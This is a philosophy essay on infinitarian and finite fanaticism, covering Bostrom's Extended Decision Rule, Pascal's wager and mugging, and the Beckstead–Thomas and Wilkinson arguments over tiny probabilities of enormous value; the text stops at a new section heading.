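# Infinitarian fanaticism: when tiny chances of infinite value decide everything

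## How a cure for moral paralysis produces fanaticism

Infinitarian fanaticism is the claim that any non-zero probability of an infinite good is better than any finite good for certain. Few philosophers set out to defend it. It follows from theories that people hold for other reasons, once those theories are applied to the possibility that the universe, or its future, contains infinitely many people. Philosophers call the study of that possibility infinite ethics, and Nick Bostrom named this difficulty the fanaticism problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). He encountered it while trying to fix a different problem, the result that nothing anyone does makes a moral difference.

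### Why ordinary summing gives no guidance

The theory in need of repair is aggregative consequentialism. It holds that acts are right or wrong by their effect on the value of the world, and that this value is the sum of the values of the world's parts, whether those parts are lives, experiences or whole societies. Classical utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, is the familiar version. Since nobody knows exactly what an act will bring about, the theory also needs a way to handle risk, and the standard one is expected value. Each act open to an agent yields a prospect, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The prospect's expected value is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent ought to do whatever has the highest expected value. For example, a rescue with a 0.5 chance of saving 100 people and a 0.5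 chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 50 lives, so it beats a rescue that saves 40 for certain.

This works as long as the sums are finite. Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed amount ε greater than zero, infinitely many of its parts have a value of at least ε and infinitely many others have a value of −ε or less. (The fixed amount is needed because infinitely many goods that shrink fast enough, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, add up to a finite total.) Our world may well be like this. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin use the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast to argue that it contains infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours, and infinitely many that differ from ours in any way physics permits. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) says more cautiously that some mainstream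 theories suggest there are infinitely many inhabited planets. Either way, the hypothesis is serious, and among infinitely many inhabitants there would be infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones.

Suppose the world is canonically infinite and someone feeds a starving city. The act adds a finite amount of good to an infinite amount, and in cardinal arithmetic, the usual arithmetic for the sizes of infinite sets, adding a finite quantity to an infinite one leaves it unchanged. Genocide adds a finite amount of bad to an infinite amount, so it doesn't change the total either. Subtracting the total bad from the total good doesn't help, because the world's net value is undefined and the answer depends on how one groups the terms. For example, infinitely many parts worth +k and infinitely many worth −k sum to plus infinity if grouped as (k + k − k) + (k + k − k) + …, but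 to minus infinity if grouped as (k − k − k) + (k − k − k) + ….

Being unsure whether the world is infinite does not restore the difference between the acts. If an agent assigns even a 1 per cent probability to the world being canonically infinite, the expected amounts of good and bad are both infinite whatever the agent does, because 1 per cent of infinity is still infinity. No act comes out better than any other. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis and thinks it refutes any theory that cannot escape it, because on such a theory causing a holocaust is no worse than preventing one. The problem also affects average utilitarianism, views that give extra weight to the worst off, and mixed theories in which the general welfare is only one consideration among several.

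Bostrom points out that an aggregationist cannot simply deny that any world is infinitely valuable. If infinitely many parts of a world each have a value above some fixed positive amount, and the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts, then the whole has infinite value, whatever anyone happens to want. Denying this means giving up the view that value adds up. Someone facing Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the rational bet, has more freedom. If rational choice depends on what a person prefers, they can reply that their desire for heaven is strong but finite. Joe Carlsmith, in *On infinite ethics*, argues for high stakes with less theory. Saving a thousand lives matters more than saving a hundred, and saving a million matters more still. Saving infinitely many lives saves more than any of these, so it must matter at least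 as much as saving any finite number.

### The Extended Decision Rule

One repair that Bostrom examines starts from the idea that even an agent who thinks the world is infinite should leave some probability that it is finite. Feeding the starving and committing genocide are on a par if the world is canonically infinite, but feeding the starving is far better if it is finite. Since feeding the starving is better in one case and worse in neither, the agent seems to have sufficient reason to choose it.

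This idea needs to be extended to cover acts that might change the chance that the world contains infinite value. Bostrom adapts George Schlesinger's suggestion about Pascal's wager, which is to choose the option most likely to secure the reward when every option has infinite expected value. Allowing for infinite penalties too gives the Extended Decision Rule (EDR), which has two stages.

1. For each available act, work out P(infinite good | act) − P(infinite bad | act). Keep only the acts for which this difference is greatest. If one act remains, the agent ought to do it.
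2. If several remain, compare their expected values on the supposition that the world is finite. The acts with the highest value are right.

"Infinite good" means a world with an infinite amount of good and at most a finite amount of bad, and "infinite bad" means the reverse. A canonically infinite world has infinite amounts of both, so it counts towards neither probability. The order of the stages gives infinite value lexical priority, which means finite value matters only when the options tie on infinite value.

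Consider three acts. A feeds a city, C feeds half of it, and B destroys a million species.

| Act | Finite consequences | P(infinite good) | P(infinite bad) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Feeds a city | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | Feeds half the city | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | Destroys a million species | 0.2 + 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.1 | 0.1 + 10⁻¹⁶ |

If only A and C are available, they tie at the first stage, the second stage compares the numbers fed, and A is right. In this case the rule cures the paralysis. If B is also available, its difference exceeds the others by 10⁻¹⁶, so it alone survives the first stage. There is then no second stage, and the loss of a million human species in a calamity on a galactic scale is never counted. Both that loss and the increment, 0.00000000000001 per cent, come from Bostrom. The chance that the increment secures an infinite good is one in ten thousand trillion,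 so the victims almost certainly die for nothing.

If the prize were finite, the same odds would not always justify the loss. By ordinary expected value, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a finite prize makes up for a loss of 10²⁰ units of value only if the prize exceeds 10³⁶ units, so anyone offered 10³⁰ should refuse. With an infinite prize, there is no such threshold to calculate.

If the two-stage design causes the fanaticism, a finer arithmetic might avoid it. The obvious candidate is the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite magnitudes but obey the familiar laws of addition and multiplication, so an infinite number plus one is a larger number. Following a suggestion of Ord's, Bostrom values a world by the sequence of its running totals. A world whose parts are worth 1, 1, 1, … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence represents an infinite hyperreal, ω. Raising the second part's value from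 1 to 3 makes the world worth ω + 2. Finite improvements now change a world's value, and expected value works without a special rule. A gamble that yields ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise is worth ω + 3(1 − p), so it is better than a certain ω + 2 exactly when p is less than 1/3.

That is a real gain, although the value of a world can now depend on the order in which one counts its parts. The hyperreal approach remains fanatical, because ω multiplied by 10⁻¹⁶ is still greater than every finite number. Ord, who has developed the approach furthest, says so explicitly.

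Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, reach the same result by a different method. Rather than compare totals, they add up the differences in value between two options at each location, such as a person or a point in space and time. If one option saves a life and everything else stays the same, the differences sum to one life, however many people live elsewhere. But if an option raises the probability that an infinite population of happy people will exist from 0.5 to 0.51, the differences sum to infinity, and no finite loss can reverse the ranking. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that any theory of this kind should put such improvements ahead of all finite considerations. The priority of infinite goods therefore comes from keeping value additive and risk neutral while making infinite outcomes comparable, and is not peculiar to the EDR.

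### Monstrous gambles and everyday deliberation

Bostrom has two objections, and they need different answers. The first concerns hypothetical cases such as the choice between A and B, where the rule makes it wrong to refuse a monstrous gamble. How much this matters depends on the standard we set for moral theories. If one shocking verdict in any conceivable case refutes a theory, the EDR fails. Someone who asks only for sensible verdicts in realistic cases could accept the result, provided nobody is ever likely to face a gamble like B.

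The other complaint is that everyone already faces infinite gambles, though less spectacular ones. One can imagine a deity who will use infinite powers for good or ill depending on whether someone gives to charity this afternoon. Because the story is coherent, it presumably deserves some positive probability, and under the EDR the slightest imbalance among such stories outweighs hunger, disease and war. People would then have to base actual moral decisions on speculation. Bostrom distinguishes this from the old charge that utilitarianism demands too much effort, which utilitarians can answer by praising people who do a decent share. Requiring less effort would not solve fanaticism, which concerns where the effort is directed.

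Very large finite stakes cause similar discomfort. A one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe will outweigh everything else if the catastrophe would strike enough people. Bostrom gives two reasons for thinking infinite stakes are worse. First, the troubling cases should come up more often. In practice, people often defeat a proposal to make a great sacrifice for a vast but finite good by pointing out that it will probably fail. That reply is useless against an infinite good unless the probability of success is smaller than every positive real number, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of failing. Second, the acts in question may be crazier than anything finite stakes would support.

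How often such cases come up depends partly on physics. Tarsney and Wilkinson note good evidence that humans can affect only a finite part of the universe, because no influence travels faster than light and the universe is heading for heat death, after which life as we know it cannot continue. They also list hypotheses on which our influence would be infinite. On some models, new universes arise from existing ones, and a later civilisation might learn to create them. Some physicists have described ways to perform infinitely many computations in a finite time, perhaps enough to simulate infinitely many minds. On some versions of the dominant cosmological model, random fluctuations will keep producing brains, and occasionally whole civilisations, forever after heat death.

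Tarsney and Wilkinson think the random fluctuations have by far the best scientific support of the three, and they are also the least troublesome. What someone does today may well determine which brains appear in the far future and what they experience, but nobody has any evidence about how, so the probability of each such event, given what we know, is the same whichever act one chooses. New universes and infinite computation are more speculative, but we have evidence that some acts are more likely than others to bring them about. Anything that makes humanity likelier to survive this century also makes it likelier that someone will one day use such technology, and even a small probability of that is enough to produce fanaticism. Carlsmith makes the same point about infinite influence generally, including a route that requires no new physics, in which one's choice is evidence about the choices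 of infinitely many copies of oneself.

### Two defences that leave the rule in place

A defender of the EDR can accept all this and still deny that it makes much practical difference, because the infinite possibilities may cancel out. For every deity who rewards charity with infinite bliss, we can imagine an equally probable one who punishes it with infinite suffering. If the probabilities balance, every act ties at the first stage, and the choice depends on finite considerations, as it always seemed to.

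Bostrom replies that the probabilities would have to balance exactly, because a remainder in the nineteenth decimal place is as decisive as one in the first. These are the probabilities that a reasonable person assigns on the available evidence, and they depend on how simple a hypothesis seems, what it resembles, who believes it, and what hunches one has. They are very unlikely to sum to zero for every pair of acts. The defence can also make matters worse, since if a hunch tips the balance, the EDR requires a finite sacrifice of any size because of that hunch.

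This seems right for most of the choices people care about, but it is a little too strong as a general claim. Cancellation holds for the random brains of the far future, because we have no evidence about how our acts affect them, and Tarsney and Wilkinson allow that what one eats for breakfast may have no effect on the probability that humanity survives. Symmetric evidence can therefore produce an exact tie, but not for choices that foreseeably affect the long-term future. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that our acts ever have exactly zero effect on the chance of an infinite payoff. They also worry that often nobody can tell whether an act raises or lowers that chance. An agent for whom nothing else effectively matters would then have no idea what to do, which is very like the paralysis the rule was meant to end.

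Alternatively, infinite considerations might not cancel at all, and might happen to favour decent behaviour. Bostrom calls a premise of this kind an empirical stabilising assumption, empirical because it could have been false. In his theological example, God will grant everyone an infinitely long life in heaven if humanity as a whole behaves well enough, and will otherwise end the world. In his naturalistic example, our descendants discover new physics and use it to create infinitely many people in an otherwise finite cosmos. An agent who follows the EDR should then try to make it likelier that such descendants exist and use their powers well. Ending world hunger probably raises the chance of this, while genocide probably lowers it. The probability of success can be minute, because only the comparison between acts matters. Research into cosmology or theology might become more urgent, but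 a richer, fairer and better educated society would also be well placed to pursue it. Bostrom concludes that the practical implications may not be very radical.

The naturalistic assumption has to be that a decent civilisation is the one likeliest to create infinite good while keeping the bad finite. Survival and technical power are not enough, because the EDR gives credit only for infinite good accompanied by at most finite bad. Suppose our descendants create an infinite population in which one life in a billion is miserable. Most people would think this a splendid achievement, but it would contain infinitely many miserable lives, so the world would be canonically infinite and would add nothing to P(infinite good). The location-by-location method also has trouble with mixed populations. When Tarsney and Wilkinson consider raising the probability of an infinite population in which good and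 bad lives alternate, their basic principles give no ranking, and they think intuition gives none either. The naturalistic assumption may be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that a decent civilisation is likelier to last.

Even if we grant the assumption, infinitarian fanaticism gives strange reasons for acting, according to Beckstead and Thomas, who call it "infinity obsession". They agree that it might bring what is best overall close to what is best on finite grounds, at least in our present situation. But the main reason to prevent climate change would be that doing so makes it slightly more likely that someone eventually finds a way to create infinite value. The suffering of the generations who would live through a hotter century would be a minor consideration. Likewise, the main reason to avoid smoking would be the chance of living long enough to receive an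 infinite benefit, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor reason.

Bostrom anticipated part of this objection and offered the defender a reply. Most people have never heard of any systematic moral theory, so the EDR is not unusually flawed if its ultimate justification is obscure, and the everyday reasons for condemning genocide remain available as proximate ones. This reply addresses the obscurity of the justification but not how little weight the EDR gives to the victims. Under the EDR, the harm to them counts against genocide only as a sign of damage to infinite prospects, or as a tiebreaker. Someone who thinks that the harm is what makes genocide wrong will not accept this, however well it is explained.

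The assumption is also false in some circumstances. Beckstead and Thomas describe one such case, which they call "Infinite research vs. utopia". Our descendants have reached the limits of technological progress and are very confident, though not certain, that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. In fact, nobody can. They must divide vast resources between building an extremely good but finite utopia and researching ways to get an infinite payoff. The assumption worked until now because a flourishing civilisation was the best means to infinite value, but here the two compete for the same resources. If these people are infinitarian fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure will make them more certain that it is hopeless, but they will continue because they value any chance of an infinite payoff above utopia, however small the chance.

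## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and the step from finite to infinite stakes

If the prize in that research project were finite, the people pursuing it would have a reason to stop after enough failures. Even so, a tiny chance of an enormous finite prize can outweigh a guaranteed good outcome, and philosophers have used the word "fanaticism" for both this result and the infinite one.

### Two principles that share a name

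The two principles differ in what the long shot offers.

- Infinitarian fanaticism: for any probability p above zero and any finite payoff x, an infinite payoff with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is better than x for certain.
- Finite fanaticism: for any probability p above zero and any finite payoff x, there is some finite payoff y such that y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is better than x for certain.

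In the finite principle, y can depend on p and x. A finite fanatic can therefore turn down any particular prize if its probability is low enough, and so has to consider how low the probability is.

The labels vary. Bostrom used "fanaticism" to mean the infinitarian kind. Beckstead and Thomas call the finite principle "recklessness", while Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, calls a version of it "Fanaticism".

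Wilkinson's version is slightly stronger than recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas measure payoffs from a fixed baseline, such as the number of lives saved. Wilkinson requires the long shot to be better on every scale that correctly represents the differences in value between outcomes. Like the Celsius scale, such a scale has no natural zero, so the outcome numbered 0 might be a world full of bliss or a world full of misery. Suppose a rule first minimises the probability of a world with more bad than good in it, and only then maximises expected value. When payoffs are measured from an empty world, neither option can turn out worse than neutral, so the rule simply maximises expected value and is reckless. But when they are measured from a miserable world, the rule favours an option that is certain to lift the world just above neutral over any long shot that would probably leave the misery in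 place. Someone who follows this rule therefore accepts recklessness about lives added to an empty world but rejects Wilkinson's principle.

Wilkinson illustrates the problem with a case called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria with the money. The second studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which is unlikely, positronium computers could run blissful minds forever. So there is a tiny probability that infinitely many blissful lives depend on your donating to the second charity.

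If that probability is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the infinitarian fanatic still funds the research, and would do so even if the bednets saved a billion people. The result changes if success would instead create a finite number of blissful lives, each worth as much as the life saved. By expected value, the research then beats saving one life only if it would create more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and beats saving a billion only if it would create more than 10¹⁰⁹. A donor offered 10⁹⁰ lives should therefore buy the bednets. Finite fanaticism implies only that some finite number of lives is large enough to justify funding the research. Many people will still object to that, since in either version the donor who funds the research almost certainly lets someone die without achieving anything.

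### Pascal's wager and the coin toss

Pascal's wager is the oldest argument of this kind, although it concerns what is good for the person choosing. Its modern form uses utility, a number for how much an outcome counts in choice, and expected utility, which is calculated like expected value. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) sets out three premises. The first is that rationality requires you to give God's existence some positive probability p. The second is that rationality requires you to choose the act with the highest expected utility when there is one. The third is that the utilities are as follows, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite.

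| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

Wagering for God means adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death. If p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite utilities, the expected utility of wagering for God is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₂, which is infinite however small p is. The expected utility of wagering against God is p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. Pascal concludes that you must wager for God.

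Critics usually attack the premises. An atheist may insist that p is zero, and Diderot pointed out that there may be other gods to consider. Hájek, who develops earlier arguments by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, grants all three premises and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Wagering for God only if a fair coin lands heads has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright, because half of infinity is infinity. So does wagering for God only if you roll a six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. Even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer should give some positive probability to ending up a believer, so going for the beer also has infinite expected utility. Every act then ties for best, and infinitarian paralysis arises again, this time in one person's choice about their own future.

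The coin toss does not refute infinitarian fanaticism, because a half chance of heaven still beats every finite reward. The problem is that a good chance of heaven and a poor one both get the same expected utility, ∞. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, discuss a simple case in which someone is offered either a 0.9 chance or a 0.1 chance of infinite utility and should clearly take the 0.9 chance.

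Schlesinger's rule of maximising the probability of the prize, which Bostrom adapted for the EDR, gives that answer. Wagering outright secures heaven with probability p, the coin toss with about p/2 and the die with about p/6, if we ignore the chance of coming to believe later by some other route. Hájek notes that the rule is an extra premise that Pascal never stated, but also shows how to build the same ranking into the utilities. Each outcome has an amount of earthly value and an amount of heavenly value, salvation is worth one heavenly unit, and heavenly value has lexical priority. Wagering for God then has an expected heavenly value of p, and the coin toss has only p/2. This repair makes the argument more fanatical, because Pascal's own arithmetic already put any chance of heaven above every earthly good, and the repaired version does the same for any *increase* in that chance.

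Infinite stakes conflict with continuity, an axiom of standard expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. Continuity requires that some gamble between salvation and nothing be exactly as good as the dollar. Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that controls the probability of salvation. The gamble is better than the dollar at every setting above zero, and worse at zero. If the prize were large but finite, the gamble and the dollar would be equally good at some setting. Finite fanaticism therefore does not by itself require giving up continuity.

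A finite prize could still achieve most of what Pascal wanted. Hájek observes that only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so there is a lowest probability among those who give God's existence a positive one. If that probability is 10⁻²⁰, and the most anyone could gain on earth by wagering against God is 100 units, a heaven worth somewhat more than 10²² units would make wagering for God the best bet for all of them. The coin toss is no longer a problem, because halving the chance of a finite prize lowers its expected value.

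### A mugging with strictly finite stakes

Pascal's mugging replaces heaven with a stranger's promise or threat. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if they don't get it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below. 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. Yudkowsky posed the problem for an artificial intelligence that judges hypotheses by their complexity and, unlike a person, would not dismiss the threat as absurd. A more complex hypothesis gets a lower probability, but the number of victims can grow much faster than the complexity of the threat, so multiplying that number by the probability still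 gives an enormous expected loss.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the threat into an offer and adds figures. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise at 1 in 1,000, and the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly replies that such a large payment is less likely than a small one. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and, before making a specific promise, asks for the probability of delivering on *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.

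That answer leads Pascal to hand over his wallet. It contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. He counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, isn't risk averse and doesn't discount the future. At these odds, a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be worth as much to him as the wallet, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, less the one he gives up. When Pascal says that he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet. Doubts about infinite value are therefore no reason to refuse the mugger's offer.

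Pascal might try to protect himself by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue and have him do this. He puts the probability of receiving x days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then says that a crowd of colleagues is silently making the same promise, and that their number grows exponentially with the number of days promised. Pascal can make his probabilities fall even faster, but he admits that he would do so only to keep his wallet.

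Hiller and Hasan's own answer is that there are many muggers. Perhaps one of the colleagues will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused to pay. Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel, and keeping his wallet has the higher expected value. On this view, the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention to the fantastic possibilities on only one side of the choice. Hiller and Hasan do not recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. A frivolous drive has a slight chance of making climate change worse and no equal chance of helping, so the risk still counts.

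Suppose Pascal thinks that refusing is 99 per cent as likely to bring the reward as paying is. With Bostrom's figures, paying is worth 100 − 1 = 99 happy days in expectation, and refusing is also worth 99, so he is indifferent. If the mugger now promises ten times as much and the probabilities stay the same, paying is better by nine days. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, whatever tiny difference remains will dominate the decision. A finite reward, unlike an infinite one, has to be large enough for that difference to outweigh what Pascal pays, but the mugger can promise any amount.

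Hiller and Hasan also argue that the mugger's offer should not make Pascal more inclined to pay. A being who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss would hardly bother with a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. This is a good reason to think the powers less likely, but it lowers the probability of a reward whether or not Pascal pays. Pascal needs a reason to think that the mugger's stated terms, pay and be rewarded, are no guide at all to what a powerful being would do. He might have one, since such a being could be testing whether he is greedy, but the chances of reward for paying and for refusing are no more likely to balance exactly here than among Bostrom's deities.

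The reply is weakest when we understand something about how an act would produce the payoff. In Dyson's Wager, funding positronium research is more likely to lead to positronium computers than funding bednets is, and nobody has described an equally likely way for bednets to produce infinitely many lives. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, constructs a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday acts might affect it. Hiller and Hasan concede that their reply works against Balfour only where the risks are symmetrical, though they believe that at least some of them are. "Many muggers" is also an argument about which probabilities Pascal should assign, whereas finite fanaticism concerns prospects whose probabilities are already given. Finite fanaticism could therefore be true even if nobody should ever pay an actual mugger.

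### From finite to infinitarian fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas use a four-premise argument to show that it is very hard to accept fanaticism about finite values without also accepting it about infinite ones. Someone might want to reject the infinite version because they think infinite values are too strange to reason about.

1. Finite fanaticism, in the form of recklessness, is true.
2. An infinite payoff is better than any finite one.
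3. If one prospect's outcome would be at least as good as another's no matter what happens, then the first prospect is at least as good as the second. Beckstead and Thomas call this outcome-outcome dominance.
4. Betterness is transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Let C be any finite payoff received with certainty, say one life saved, and choose any probability above zero, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰. By premise 1, some finite number of lives is large enough that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of saving them is better than C. Call that prospect B. Let A save infinitely many lives in exactly the circumstances in which B saves its finite number, and nobody otherwise. By premise 2, A's outcome is better than B's in those circumstances, and the outcomes are the same in all others. So A is at least as good as B by premise 3, and better than C by premise 4. Since this holds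 for any finite C and any probability above zero, infinitarian fanaticism follows.

The argument does not depend on expected value theory, so rejecting that theory is not enough to escape it. Premise 2 is stronger than necessary, because the argument works if an infinite payoff is merely *at least as good as* any finite one. Carlsmith's point about saving more and more lives was meant to establish only this weaker claim. Rejecting premise 3 means denying that A is at least as good as B, even though A offers a bigger prize on the same terms. Wilkinson makes the same step with stochastic dominance, which compares only the chances of doing at least as well as each possible outcome, so the two prizes need not arrive in the same circumstances.

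Adding one more premise, eventwise dominance, yields a stronger conclusion. This is the principle that A is better than B if A is at least as good supposing that some event happens, and better supposing that it doesn't. Suppose that A gives a 0.500001 chance of an infinite payoff and nothing otherwise. B gives a 0.5 chance of the same payoff and a finite utopia otherwise, and A yields the infinite payoff whenever B does. If B yields the infinite payoff, the two are equally good. If it doesn't, B gives utopia for certain and A gives a 0.000002 chance of the infinite payoff, which is better according to infinitarian fanaticism. So A is better overall. Beckstead and Thomas call the general result generalised infinity obsession: a higher probability of an infinite payoff is better than a lower one, whatever finite payoff accompanies the lower one. The EDR stipulated a priority of this kind, but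 here it follows from a principle about finite stakes, together with assumptions that most decision theorists find modest.

### Why the argument does not run backwards

Infinitarian fanaticism does not imply finite fanaticism, as the following example, which is the author's own, shows. Let saving n lives have a utility of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so that saving one life has a utility of 1/2 and saving two has 3/4. Utility rises with each life saved but stays below 1 for any finite number. Suppose also that infinite payoffs have lexical priority, so that prospects are compared first by their probability of an infinite payoff, and expected utility is used only to break ties. Any chance of saving infinitely many lives is then better than saving any finite number for certain, so infinitarian fanaticism is true. But saving one life for certain has an expected utility of 0.5, while a 40 per cent chance of saving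 any finite number, however large, has less than 0.4, so finite fanaticism is false.

If we instead give an infinite payoff a utility of 1 and rank everything by expected utility, infinitarian fanaticism fails too. Saving infinitely many lives is still better than saving any finite number, but a 40 per cent chance of doing so has an expected utility of only 0.4, compared with 0.5 for saving one life for certain. The generalised form also fails, because a 30 per cent chance of the infinite payoff, with one life saved otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 and is therefore better than a 40 per cent chance with nothing otherwise. These particular utilities imply far too much caution to be a serious proposal, but a utility function that rose more slowly towards its ceiling would have the same structure. Someone who wants to avoid infinitarian fanaticism must therefore reject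 finite fanaticism and also deny infinite payoffs lexical priority.

Even someone who accepts both kinds of fanaticism still needs a way to rank different infinite outcomes and gambles over them, which Carlsmith points out is the harder problem. Suppose there are infinitely many immortal people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, who all start out happy. On the first day person 1 becomes miserable forever, on the second day person 2 does, and the pattern continues. On any given day only finitely many people are miserable and infinitely many are happy, yet each person has finitely many happy days followed by an eternity of misery. In a second world the happiness and misery are swapped. Someone who compares the worlds day by day will prefer the first, and someone who compares them person by person, as Carlsmith does, will prefer the second. A fanatic who would give up any finite good for an infinite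 one still needs to know which of these worlds to choose, and what chance of getting one would justify risking the other.

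## Arguments for accepting fanaticism, and the replies

Finite fanaticism leads to the infinitarian kind with only modest extra assumptions, so the best defence of people who give up utopia for hopeless research may be an argument that doesn't involve infinity. Such arguments used to be scarce. Wilkinson observes that even philosophers who accepted fanatical verdicts mostly did so because those verdicts followed from expected value theory. The newer arguments don't assume that theory, so a critic has to reject something else.

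### The devil's deals

On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Every later trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, and each one looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has a probability below 10⁻²¹ of working, and you die that night.

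Beckstead and Thomas use this story to show that every theory of how to rank prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features.

- Recklessness, or finite fanaticism: any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- Timidity: in some cases no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability, so the devil could not make that trade worthwhile whatever he offered.
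- Non-transitivity: each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

The argument does not depend on the particular numbers 10 and 0.999. If a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability, then finitely many slight falls lead from certainty down to any probability above zero, and by transitivity the last prospect is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas do not pursue the option of rejecting transitivity, though they allow that their paradox might reasonably make someone more confident that transitivity fails.

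Wilkinson, who gives a similar argument about saving lives, admits that a reader might find timidity the easiest of the three to accept. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a raffle. There is a 0.1 chance that someone draws a golden ticket, which sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose a timid theory implies that no number of lives saved with probability 0.099 would be better than this. The mechanism could be changed to save 10,000 lives but fail one time in a hundred, still saving 999 when it fails. This change brings a 0.099 chance of saving 9,000 more people and a 0.001 chance of saving one fewer, so it seems plainly worth making. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails, which the theory implies is no better than the original. The theory must therefore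 imply that at least one of the changes is not an improvement, even though each multiplies a likely benefit by ten at the risk of a single life.

Most people still recoil from the devil's last ticket. Wilkinson thinks we should give that reaction little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Beckstead and Thomas add that nobody can really picture payoffs of this size. But these doubts also apply to the argument for taking the ticket, which relies on the intuition that 10⁴⁰⁰⁰¹ happy years are enough of an improvement on 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ to justify a small risk.

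### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson's next argument relies on a principle he calls Scale Independence. If one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose finite fanaticism is false because saving 1,000 lives for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. There are then two possibilities for smaller certain benefits.

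A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people might be better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying the number of people saved in each option by 1,000 gives a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten trillion people and a certainty of saving 1,000. By hypothesis, the long shot is no longer better, so the ranking has changed and Scale Independence is false.

Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit, however large, is never better than a certain benefit, however trivial. Then any series of probabilities from one in a million up to 1, however closely spaced, must contain two neighbours such that no benefit at the lower probability is better than any benefit at the higher one. Without such a pair, a chain of trades like the devil's would lead from a certain benefit all the way down to the long shot. An opponent of fanaticism might have to hold, for example, that a 0.01 chance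 of saving everyone alive is no better than a 0.0100001 chance of sparing someone a headache. But fanatics also react sharply to a tiny difference, between no chance and a minute chance. Wilkinson answers that going from impossible to possible is a difference in kind, whereas going from 0.01 to 0.0100001 is only a difference of degree.

Opponents who dislike the headache comparison can reject Scale Independence. Wilkinson regards this as incoherent for someone who thinks that every life adds the same value. On that view, value has no natural unit, so it should make no difference whether the numbers are 1 and 2 or 1,000 and 2,000. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that expected utility theory allows a person to be averse to risk in value itself. Such a person can agree that the thousandth life matters as much as the first and still prefer safer options as the stakes rise. Scale Independence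 excludes that attitude, so it assumes much of what the two sides disagree about.

### Lives that no choice affects

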